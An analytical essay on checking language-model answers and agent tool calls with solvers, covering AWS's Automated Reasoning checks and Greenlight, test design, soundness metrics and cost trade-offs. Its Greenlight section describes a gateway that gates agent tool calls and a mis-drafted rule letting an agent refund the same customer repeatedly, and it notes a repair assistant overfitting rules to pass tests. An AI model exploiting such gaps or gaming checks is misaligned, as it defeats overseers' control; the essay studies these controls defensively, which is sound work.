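In the allowed situation, Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, which fits both formulas. In the forbidden situation, they both repair televisions. The correct formula rules this out, but the wrong one permits it as long as there is some other machine that they don't both repair. Z3 then returns `sat` for the wrong formula instead of `unsat`, and the language model gets the failed case as a hint for correcting the formula.

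The system marks its answer as verified if every constraint passes, the program yields exactly one answer, and no constraint is always true. The table gives the results with GPT-4. Coverage is the share of questions with a verified answer, and precision is the share of verified answers that are correct.

| Dataset | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law-school puzzles) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
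| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling say that every verified answer marked wrong had a faulty label, which would make precision 100% throughout. They checked the AR-LSAT corrections against the original test answers. But judging from the coverage figures, only about 50 answers were verified on each of AR-LSAT and FOLIO, so a true error rate of a few percent could easily have produced no errors.

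With the weaker GPT-3.5, coverage fell to between 0% and 16.2%, but precision stayed near 95% or higher where anything passed. Five wrong answers got through. Two did so because there were too few test cases. For example, one program merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into one predicate, and no test case described someone who was only nice or only kind. In a third, the model negated "Fiona is quiet" in both the constraint and the test case. The other two programs contained constraints that aren't in the puzzle.

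The test cases also come from a language model, so this method depends on cases being easier to get right than general rules. A sample of failed verifications supports that. The program alone was wrong in 53.3% of them, the test case alone in 10% and both in 23.3%. The rest came from badly formed programs.

One allowed and one forbidden case are not enough for many rules. The museum rule, "You may enter only if you have a ticket", shows why. Each cell gives the solver's answer for a formula and a case:

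| Case | Correct answer | mayEnter → hasTicket | hasTicket → mayEnter | mayEnter ↔ hasTicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, may enter | `sat` | `sat` | `sat` | `sat` |
| No ticket, may enter | `unsat` | `unsat` | `sat` | `unsat` |
| Ticket, may not enter | `sat` | `sat` | `unsat` | `unsat` |

The case in the second row exposes the reversed arrow, but only the case in the third row exposes the error in the last formula. A tester who tries only the obvious allowed and forbidden cases will miss that error. Numerical limits also need test cases at the limit and just on either side of it.

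Test cases that don't come from a model are better evidence. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests formal specifications of programs on real input and output files from programming problems. It first tries a solver on each case and may run the specification as code if the solver can't decide. Specifications that accept every output will almost certainly fail these tests. An airline's past refund decisions could serve the same purpose for a formal model of its policy, if staff decided them correctly.

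### Cases that the solver generates

A solver can produce test cases from the policy model. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* calls them scenarios, each a set of values that the rules allow. The tool first shows the scenarios most likely to reveal a mistake, and a person who knows the policy decides whether each one should be possible.

Suppose full-time employees need at least 12 months' service for parental leave, and the tool shows this scenario:

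```
isFullTime = true
tenureMonths = 3
eligibleForParentalLeave = true
```

The reviewer rejects the scenario and explains why, and the service proposes a change to the rules. The scenario is possible because the handbook's rule, as translated, doesn't deny leave to anyone. A reviewer comparing the rule with the handbook's sentence might miss this, since the two look alike.

An and colleagues write that when a scenario is rejected, the mismatch "isolates the error to the policy model". No claim has to be translated, because the scenario's values are already in the policy model's own variables, and the solver has proved what follows from them.

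Reviewing scenarios can miss two kinds of error. The first is a missing concept, because scenarios include only concepts in the vocabulary. If the policy model has no variable for 30 days' notice, every scenario omits it, and one in which a full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible will look right. The second is a rule that is purely too strong, because scenarios show only what the rules allow. The museum formula that admits every ticket holder, for example, rules out real situations and adds no false ones, so every scenario it produces looks realistic. To find such a rule, a reviewer also has to ask about excluded cases, such as whether a ticket holder can ever be turned away.

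### Questions and answers as tests

Users can also write tests in ordinary language, each with a question, an answer and the finding they expect. In AWS's example, an employee writes that she has worked full-time for 2 years and asks about parental leave. The chatbot answers yes, and the expected finding is "valid". The test passes only if the models translate "2 years" as 24 months and her eligibility then follows from the rules.

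Because such a test runs the whole process, a failure may come from the rules or from the translation of the claim. AWS recommends starting with scenarios to get the rules right before testing the translation. If a question then fails and a value is wrong, such as `tenureMonths = 2`, the likely cause is the variable's description. If the values are correct, the likely cause is the rules. The tests should include wrong answers, because a policy model that proves false claims can still pass every test that expects "valid".

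AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that saves users time by generating test questions and answers from the source document. These tests are weaker evidence than tests a user writes, because if the model that writes them misreads an exception in the same way as the model that wrote the rules, the test will pass.

### Repairing rules until the tests pass

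In June 2026, AWS added a workflow that finds changes that make a policy model pass its tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example in which a chatbot promises parental leave to a part-time employee with 8 months' service. The expected test result is "invalid", but the service returns "valid" because one rule grants leave after 6 months and no rule excludes part-time staff. The user supplies the source document and, optionally, an instruction such as "make part-time employees ineligible". The workflow proposes a change, tries it on the saved tests and adjusts it until the failing tests pass. It then shows the changed rules with the test results before and after, and the changes take effect only if the user accepts them.

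AWS's guide *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns that the assistant, which can propose repairs to a policy, may fit a rule too closely to one example. In the guide's homework policy, it might add a rule that no submission is ever acceptable, which would make a failing test pass but also reject every valid submission.

A larger set of tests would expose that repair, but milder overfitting could survive. AWS is too generous in advising that users can accept a change with confidence if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. The program has adjusted the rules to those same tests, and AWS's example has only four. Users should keep some tests out of the service until the repair is finished. AWS also offers a "fidelity report", which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they match it, and links each rule to the statements behind it. A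 fall in the accuracy score after a repair suggests that the rules have drifted from the text.

### Conflicting rules and empty conditions

Some faults are visible in the rules without any test case. AWS gives this pair as an example of a conflict:

```
(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)
(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))
```

Like the park's discount rules for seniors, these rules are consistent only if nobody meets both conditions. The service would return "impossible" for a full-time newcomer, and it would approve the claim that someone with 3 months' service can't be full-time. The check for impossible premises wouldn't prevent that approval, because someone with 3 months' service could be part-time.

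To find such a conflict, a program asserts all the rules together with the conditions of the two suspect rules, here `isFullTime` and `(<= tenureMonths 6)`. If the solver returns `unsat`, the combination is impossible under the policy model, and a person has to decide whether it is also impossible in practice. Testing each condition separately would miss the conflict, because the rules allow full-time employees and also allow newcomers. A fast solver could check all of the roughly 1.1 million pairs formed by the 1,467 rules from Amazon's 274-page document, but there are more than 500 million groups of three.

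AWS suggests merging the two rules:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 6)) eligibleForLeave)
```

This removes the conflict, but if it replaces both rules, no rule denies leave to newcomers any more. Narrowing the first rule this way and keeping the second is safer.

A claim can also be empty. A solver will always prove "You either qualify or you don't", for example, because it follows from any policy. An and colleagues' service warns when a premise or conclusion is true or false regardless of the rules.

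### What reviewers see

Reviewing every rule by hand is the most direct check. An and colleagues show the rules in SMT-LIB for experts and in structured English for everyone else. Fixed templates such as "if ... then ..." produce the English, so no language model can hide an omission by rewording the rule. The parental-leave rule without its notice period would read roughly "If isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is greater than 12, then mayTakeLeave is true." A manager comparing this with the handbook could see that the notice period is missing.

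Finding the passage behind a rule in a long handbook is tedious. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from a policy's rules and variables to the passages they came from. The links are more useful for finding wrong rules than missing ones, because a sentence that produced no rule has no link. Somebody still has to read the document to find such sentences.

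Reviewers who read one rule at a time also miss faults that arise when rules combine. In the Ryanair model, two conflicting refund rules each match their own sentence, and the conflict appears only in a case that involves both. An and colleagues therefore treat testing as a necessary addition to review when there are many rules.

Expert review does not reliably catch errors. *STL* (2023) reports an experiment in which people, some without training in formal methods, judged whether specifications in temporal logic made a system behave safely. The results suggest that these specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are. Reviewers may do better with rules that have no quantifiers or temporal operators, since these are simpler. But experts also overlooked the errors in 22 of the 200 geometry statements that a program later refuted.

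Review is also slow. An and colleagues spent several person-hours on one airline's refund policy. At a minute per rule, reading 1,467 rules once would take about 24 hours, not counting time to consider how they interact.

### Review and testing of an airline's policy

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to compare the policy model the program had written with a version that people had corrected with the help of the tools. The 62 test items came in roughly equal parts from statements in the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and questions and answers written by three people. The team judged each claim by hand and found 44 valid and 18 not valid.

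| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Invalid claims approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness rate | 96.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

An "invalid" claim here is one that doesn't follow from the policy. The two wrong approvals are 11.1% of those claims, although the paper reports 8.7%.

The clearest benefit is higher recall. The corrected model approved nearly twice as many valid claims as before, but still fewer than half of all valid claims.

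The soundness rate of 100% is much weaker evidence because the test included only 18 invalid claims. If the corrected system wrongly approved 15% of invalid claims, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.85¹⁸) of approving none of the 18, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 15% at the usual 95% confidence. Even if the corrections had left the rate at 2 in 18, there would be a 12% chance of no wrong approvals.

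The team had also run some of the tests while correcting the model, and held out only about a third. If the invalid claims were spread evenly across the tests, about six were new to the corrected model, and no errors in six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of invalid claims get through, a company would need to test about 300 new invalid claims without wrongly approving any.

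## Deciding which translations to accept

Every check on a translation lets some wrong formulas through, and the stricter checks also reject many correct ones. Whoever runs a checker should therefore decide how much evidence to require before releasing an answer based mainly on how harmful it would be to accept a wrong formula compared with rejecting a correct one.

### The cost of approving and the cost of declining

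Suppose an airline's chatbot has drafted an answer about a refund. If the answer is wrong, sending it costs the airline an amount F on average, in mistaken refunds, complaints and lost trust. Passing the question to an employee costs D, whether or not the draft was right. If e is the chance that an approved answer is wrong, sending it costs eF on average, so approval pays when

e < D/F

If staff time costs $5 per question and a wrong promise costs $400, approving answers saves money only if fewer than 1.25% of the approved answers are wrong. In the benchmark that An and colleagues ran, 5.6% of approvals were wrong at the strictest setting. At that rate, the service saves money only if a wrong approval costs less than about 18 times as much as a declined answer.

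Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones. By the same arithmetic, the stricter rule is worth using if a wrong approval is more than about ten times as bad as a declined answer, before counting the two extra model calls.

A wrong answer about baggage sizes might cost a few dollars, while a wrong promise of a 0% loan might cost thousands. An application could require all three translations to agree for answers about money and accept two out of three elsewhere.

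### Declined answers and waiting time

At the strictest setting, Amazon's service declined the answer in 1,510 of its 1,689 decisions. In 962 of those (64%), the answer was valid. Valid answers made up 67% of the whole test, so a decline is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong. An "invalid" finding may be more informative than the others, but the published counts don't list each finding separately.

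An application therefore shouldn't tell customers that a declined answer is false. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether one text follows from another, applies this principle to individual steps of reasoning. The method leaves out any step it can't translate or prove, and never counts that step against the model's answer. The share of steps the prover confirms then helps predict whether the answer is reliable.

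An and colleagues regard declines as deferrals, not failures, because the application can rewrite the answer or pass the question to a person. But if a chatbot gave 1,000 answers a day and the service declined 89% of them, as in the benchmark, staff who spent three minutes on each declined answer would need about 45 hours a day. Most of these answers would have to be handled by rewriting or by a policy model that people have corrected.

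Customers also have to wait an average of 5 to 15 seconds for a check with three translations. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service checks only complete responses, so the application can't show the text while the model is writing it. The delay grows with the number of variables in the policy model, and AWS charges for every check, whatever the finding. Three rounds of rewriting require four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds in total, not counting the time to write the text. That is fine for an email but slow for a live chat. AWS suggests storing the results of repeated questions, which works as long as the application deletes them when the policy model changes.

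### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues aimed for a soundness rate of at least 99%, and their service reached 99.4%. They modeled the target on safety-critical engineering, where engineers measure reliability in "nines", and calculated the rate over all decisions to suit companies that run busy chatbots. They acknowledge that a system can raise its score by declining.

Approving few claims raises the score so much that a checker approving 3% of the benchmark's claims at random would score 99%. About a third of the claims are invalid, so it would wrongly approve only about 1% of the benchmark. The service still does far better than chance. Of the 179 claims it approved, 10 were invalid, compared with about 59 in a random selection of that size.

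The rate also depends on the share of valid claims. The next table varies only this share, assuming that the service approves 14.9% of valid claims and 1.8% of the others, as in the benchmark.

| Share of claims that are valid | Soundness rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.6% | 67.6% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 89.3% |
| 67% (the benchmark) | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

If the chatbot is usually wrong, about one in three approvals is false, but the soundness rate hardly changes. The 1.8% figure applies better to another company, though it depends on the kinds of wrong answers in the test. An and colleagues caution that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models actually make.

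Other researchers use different denominators. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that neural networks need symbolic checkers to guarantee correct solutions, adopts a limit of less than 1% violations and finds learned judges too error-prone to meet it. If that limit applies to the share of invalid claims approved, Amazon's service also fails to meet it, although its solver is sound. Acar and Goldweber measured how often their language model was right when it judged that a formula satisfied a rule. They reported 96%, excluding the cases that their formulas couldn't settle. Amazon's denominator, by contrast, includes every case in which the service declined to approve.

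The number of decisions also overstates the size of the test. Each claim counts three times, so the ten wrong approvals could come from as few as four claims. Each run averaged three or four wrong approvals among 563 claims, so the true soundness rate could be as low as about 98.3% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because the claims concern only 59 documents and one bad rule can affect every claim about its document.

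AWS's product announcements advertise accuracy without defining it or naming a test. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) also promises "provable assurance", and a second announcement, from November 2025, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper, accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct label. The service scored 42.4%, while approving every claim would have scored 67%. "Detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, which was 14.9%. Only the soundness rate comes near 99%, and a customer would be unlikely to guess that measure from the announcements. The assurance is provable only for the step from the formulas to the verdict.

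### Rival systems

An and colleagues ran the same claims through several other kinds of checker. One kind is a language model acting as judge, which reads the policy document and classifies the answer. They also tried four hallucination detectors, which are tools for finding unsupported statements:

- FACTS Grounding, a set of prompts for judging whether a document supports a response
- SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with others sampled from a model
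- RefChecker, which extracts claims and checks them against the document
- MiniCheck, an efficient fact-checker that splits a text into claims

Proof of Thought, like LINC and Logic-LM, has a model write formulas for a program to reason over. The last column shows the number of decisions for which a system couldn't produce a formal translation.

| System | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals | No translation |
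|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 100% | – | 0% | 0 | – |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 | 696 |
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 | 5 |
| Three judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 | – |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 33 | 1,149 |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 35 | – |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 | – |
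| FACTS Grounding, span by span | 95.0% | 90.4% | 70.6% | 85 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 118 | – |
| RefChecker | 91.9% | 86.3% | 76.0% | 137 | – |
| Proof of Thought | 88.8% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 189 | 0 |
| MiniCheck | 88.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 195 | – |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 83.8% | 78.3% | 87.6% | 274 | – |
| Approve everything | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 558 | – |

Only LINC and Amazon's service pass the 99% soundness target, but the soundness rate falls from the top of the table to the bottom largely because recall rises. The judge with extended thinking approved 671 claims, nearly four times as many as Amazon's service. Its approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for Amazon's service. That difference could be chance, because Amazon's service had only ten wrong approvals and both sets include repeated claims.

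LINC was the safest system, but it failed to translate 41% of the cases. Logic-LM failed to translate 68% and was also less precise than the judges, so a translation step doesn't guarantee that a system will be cautious. Amazon's service failed on only 5 cases, perhaps because it translates each claim into an existing vocabulary.

Under the cost rule, Amazon's strictest setting is the cheapest option in the table, leaving LINC aside, only if a wrong approval costs between about 13 and 18 times as much as a decline. Between about 6 and 13, the judge with extended thinking is cheapest, and below 6 SelfCheckGPT is. Above 18, it is cheapest to send every question to staff. LINC would be cheapest from about 12 to 76, but that upper limit rests on a single wrong approval, and a second would halve it. These limits hold only for the benchmark's mix of claims.

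The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amazon's service, because the judges read the documents themselves while the service used policy models that nobody had corrected. The solver also returns the rules behind an approval, which an auditor can check, whereas a judge's explanation may be wrong, as in the park example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and a current judge would probably do better, as would current translators.

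An and colleagues also gave the three judges the policy model's rules instead of the document, on a slightly smaller set of claims. Soundness rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, and recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. So some of the service's caution may come from its rules, regardless of which program applies them.

### Do rewritten answers deserve approval?

The rise from 9% to 46% valid answers after three rounds of rewriting is measured by the service's own verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the new approvals were correct.

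In a separate experiment on the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote rejected answers for up to ten rounds, using feedback from one method at a time. An and colleagues then had other methods judge the final answers. They report soundness rates over all answers. The last two columns below, calculated from these rates, show the share of approved answers that the other methods rejected.

| Source of the feedback | Approved at first | Approved after ten rounds | Rejected by three judges | Rejected by FACTS Grounding, span by span |
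|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 10.5% | 23.6% | 43% | 26% |
| Three judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | – | 11% |
| FACTS Grounding, span by span | 38.7% | 100% | 46% | – |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 99.8% | 44% | 19% |

An and colleagues conclude that their service had the highest soundness. This is true when soundness is measured over all answers, because the service approved so few. Per approved answer, the other judges disagreed with the service about as often as they disagreed with one another.

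These judges are too strict to show how many of the answers approved by Amazon's service were wrong. In the main test, the three judges rejected 68% of valid claims and FACTS Grounding rejected 29%. Rejection rates of 43% and 26% might therefore occur even if every answer the service approved were right.

Human labels are better evidence, but they covered only the 14 unanswerable questions. On those, Amazon's service approved one answer, the three judges approved nine, and the single judge and FACTS Grounding each approved all 14.

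Repeated attempts still add risk. If each check had an independent 1.8% chance of approving a wrong answer, an answer that stayed wrong would have a 7% chance of being approved within four checks and an 18% chance within eleven. Successive versions of an answer resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower. It is safer to allow only two or three rounds and to judge the final version with a method that gave no feedback on the earlier ones.

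### Rules for agents: AWS Greenlight

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026. The service controls AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or change a booking. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from material that a team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block before deciding whether to approve it. A gateway outside the agent then checks every tool call against the approved rules and denies access to any tool or network destination that the team hasn't allowed.

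This arrangement removes one of the two translations. A chatbot's answer has to be translated from a sentence into formulas, but a tool call already consists of a name, fields and values, as the analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), so the gateway can test it directly. The only translation left is from the company's documents into rules, and people can review it before the rules take effect.

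AWS makes strong claims for the service. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves a success rate of about 35% (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). An AWS director promises "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies will need to test each rule only once.

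These claims concern enforcement and don't show that a rule means what the company intended. Suppose the policy is "Agents may refund a customer up to $200 a month" and the model drafts a rule that permits any single refund of up to $200. An agent could pay the same customer $200 ten times in one day. The drafted rule doesn't conflict with any other rule, and no sequence of calls breaks it. The preview of recorded calls would not reveal the error if no agent had yet paid anyone twice. Greenlight can express the right rule, since its rules may depend on earlier events in a task, but if nobody notices that the draft is wrong, it would enforce the wrong rule every time.

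Dickson likewise observes that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not correct. He also credits AWS's documentation with listing what its proofs assume. The analysis assumes that tools report accurately, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. Some checks are inconclusive, and the access check covers only the gateway that the user names, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching another.

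When actions are denied by default, missing permissions are fairly harmless, because they block work and an employee will soon complain. Overly broad permissions are dangerous and cause no complaints, so a reviewer should look hardest at what a draft allows. Instructions such as "use good judgement with upset customers" have no obvious formula and should stay with people.

### An order of checks

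If an answer has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects only cost and speed. Cheap checks should come first, so that the expensive ones run on fewer answers.

| Order | Check | Cost | If the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translate once, parse the formulas and reject undeclared symbols | One model call | Ask the model for a repair |
| 2 | Look for text that the model left untranslated | Almost none | Decline, or have a person read that part |
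| 3 | Test for contradictory premises and for conclusions that are always true | Usually under a second | Ask the user about the facts, or report the conflicting rules |
| 4 | Test whether the conclusion follows from the rules | Usually under a second | Rewrite the answer, at most two or three times |
| 5 | Translate twice more and compare the formulas | Two model calls | Ask the user what they meant |
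| 6 | Have a judge compare the formula, or its back-translation, with the original text | One or two model calls | Send the question to a person |
| 7 | Have a person read the answer, if a mistake would be expensive | Minutes | Correct the answer |

Amazon's service translates with three models at once, which saves time. Running the extra translations only after step 4 would save money, since only answers that the rules support can be sent to customers. In the benchmark, a single translation led to approval in 344 of 1,689 cases. Translating only those cases two more times, instead of translating every case three times, would have cut the number of translation calls by more than half, but customers with approvable answers would have waited longer.

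The policy model needs its own checks before it goes live, starting with those that take the least staff time. A linter and a search for conflicting rules come first, then generated scenarios, and finally a reading of the rules against the document. If the company has records of past staff decisions, it should test the rules against them before that reading, because they can expose a wrong rule without anyone having to interpret a formula. The saved tests should run again after every change to the rules.

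For each decision, the application should record:

- the question, the answer and every rewritten version
- the versions of the source document and the policy model
- the models and prompts used, and every translation, including those that the checker discarded
- any text that no model could translate
- the threshold, the solver's finding, and the rules or assignments that came with it
- what the application did with the answer, and any later correction by staff

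AWS lets a team save a fixed version of a tested policy, so the team can repeat a check months later. If the team keeps the translations and rules, a reviewer can tell whether a false approval came from a bad rule or a misread claim. Staff should also read a random sample of approved answers every week, because few customers will report a mistake in their own favour.
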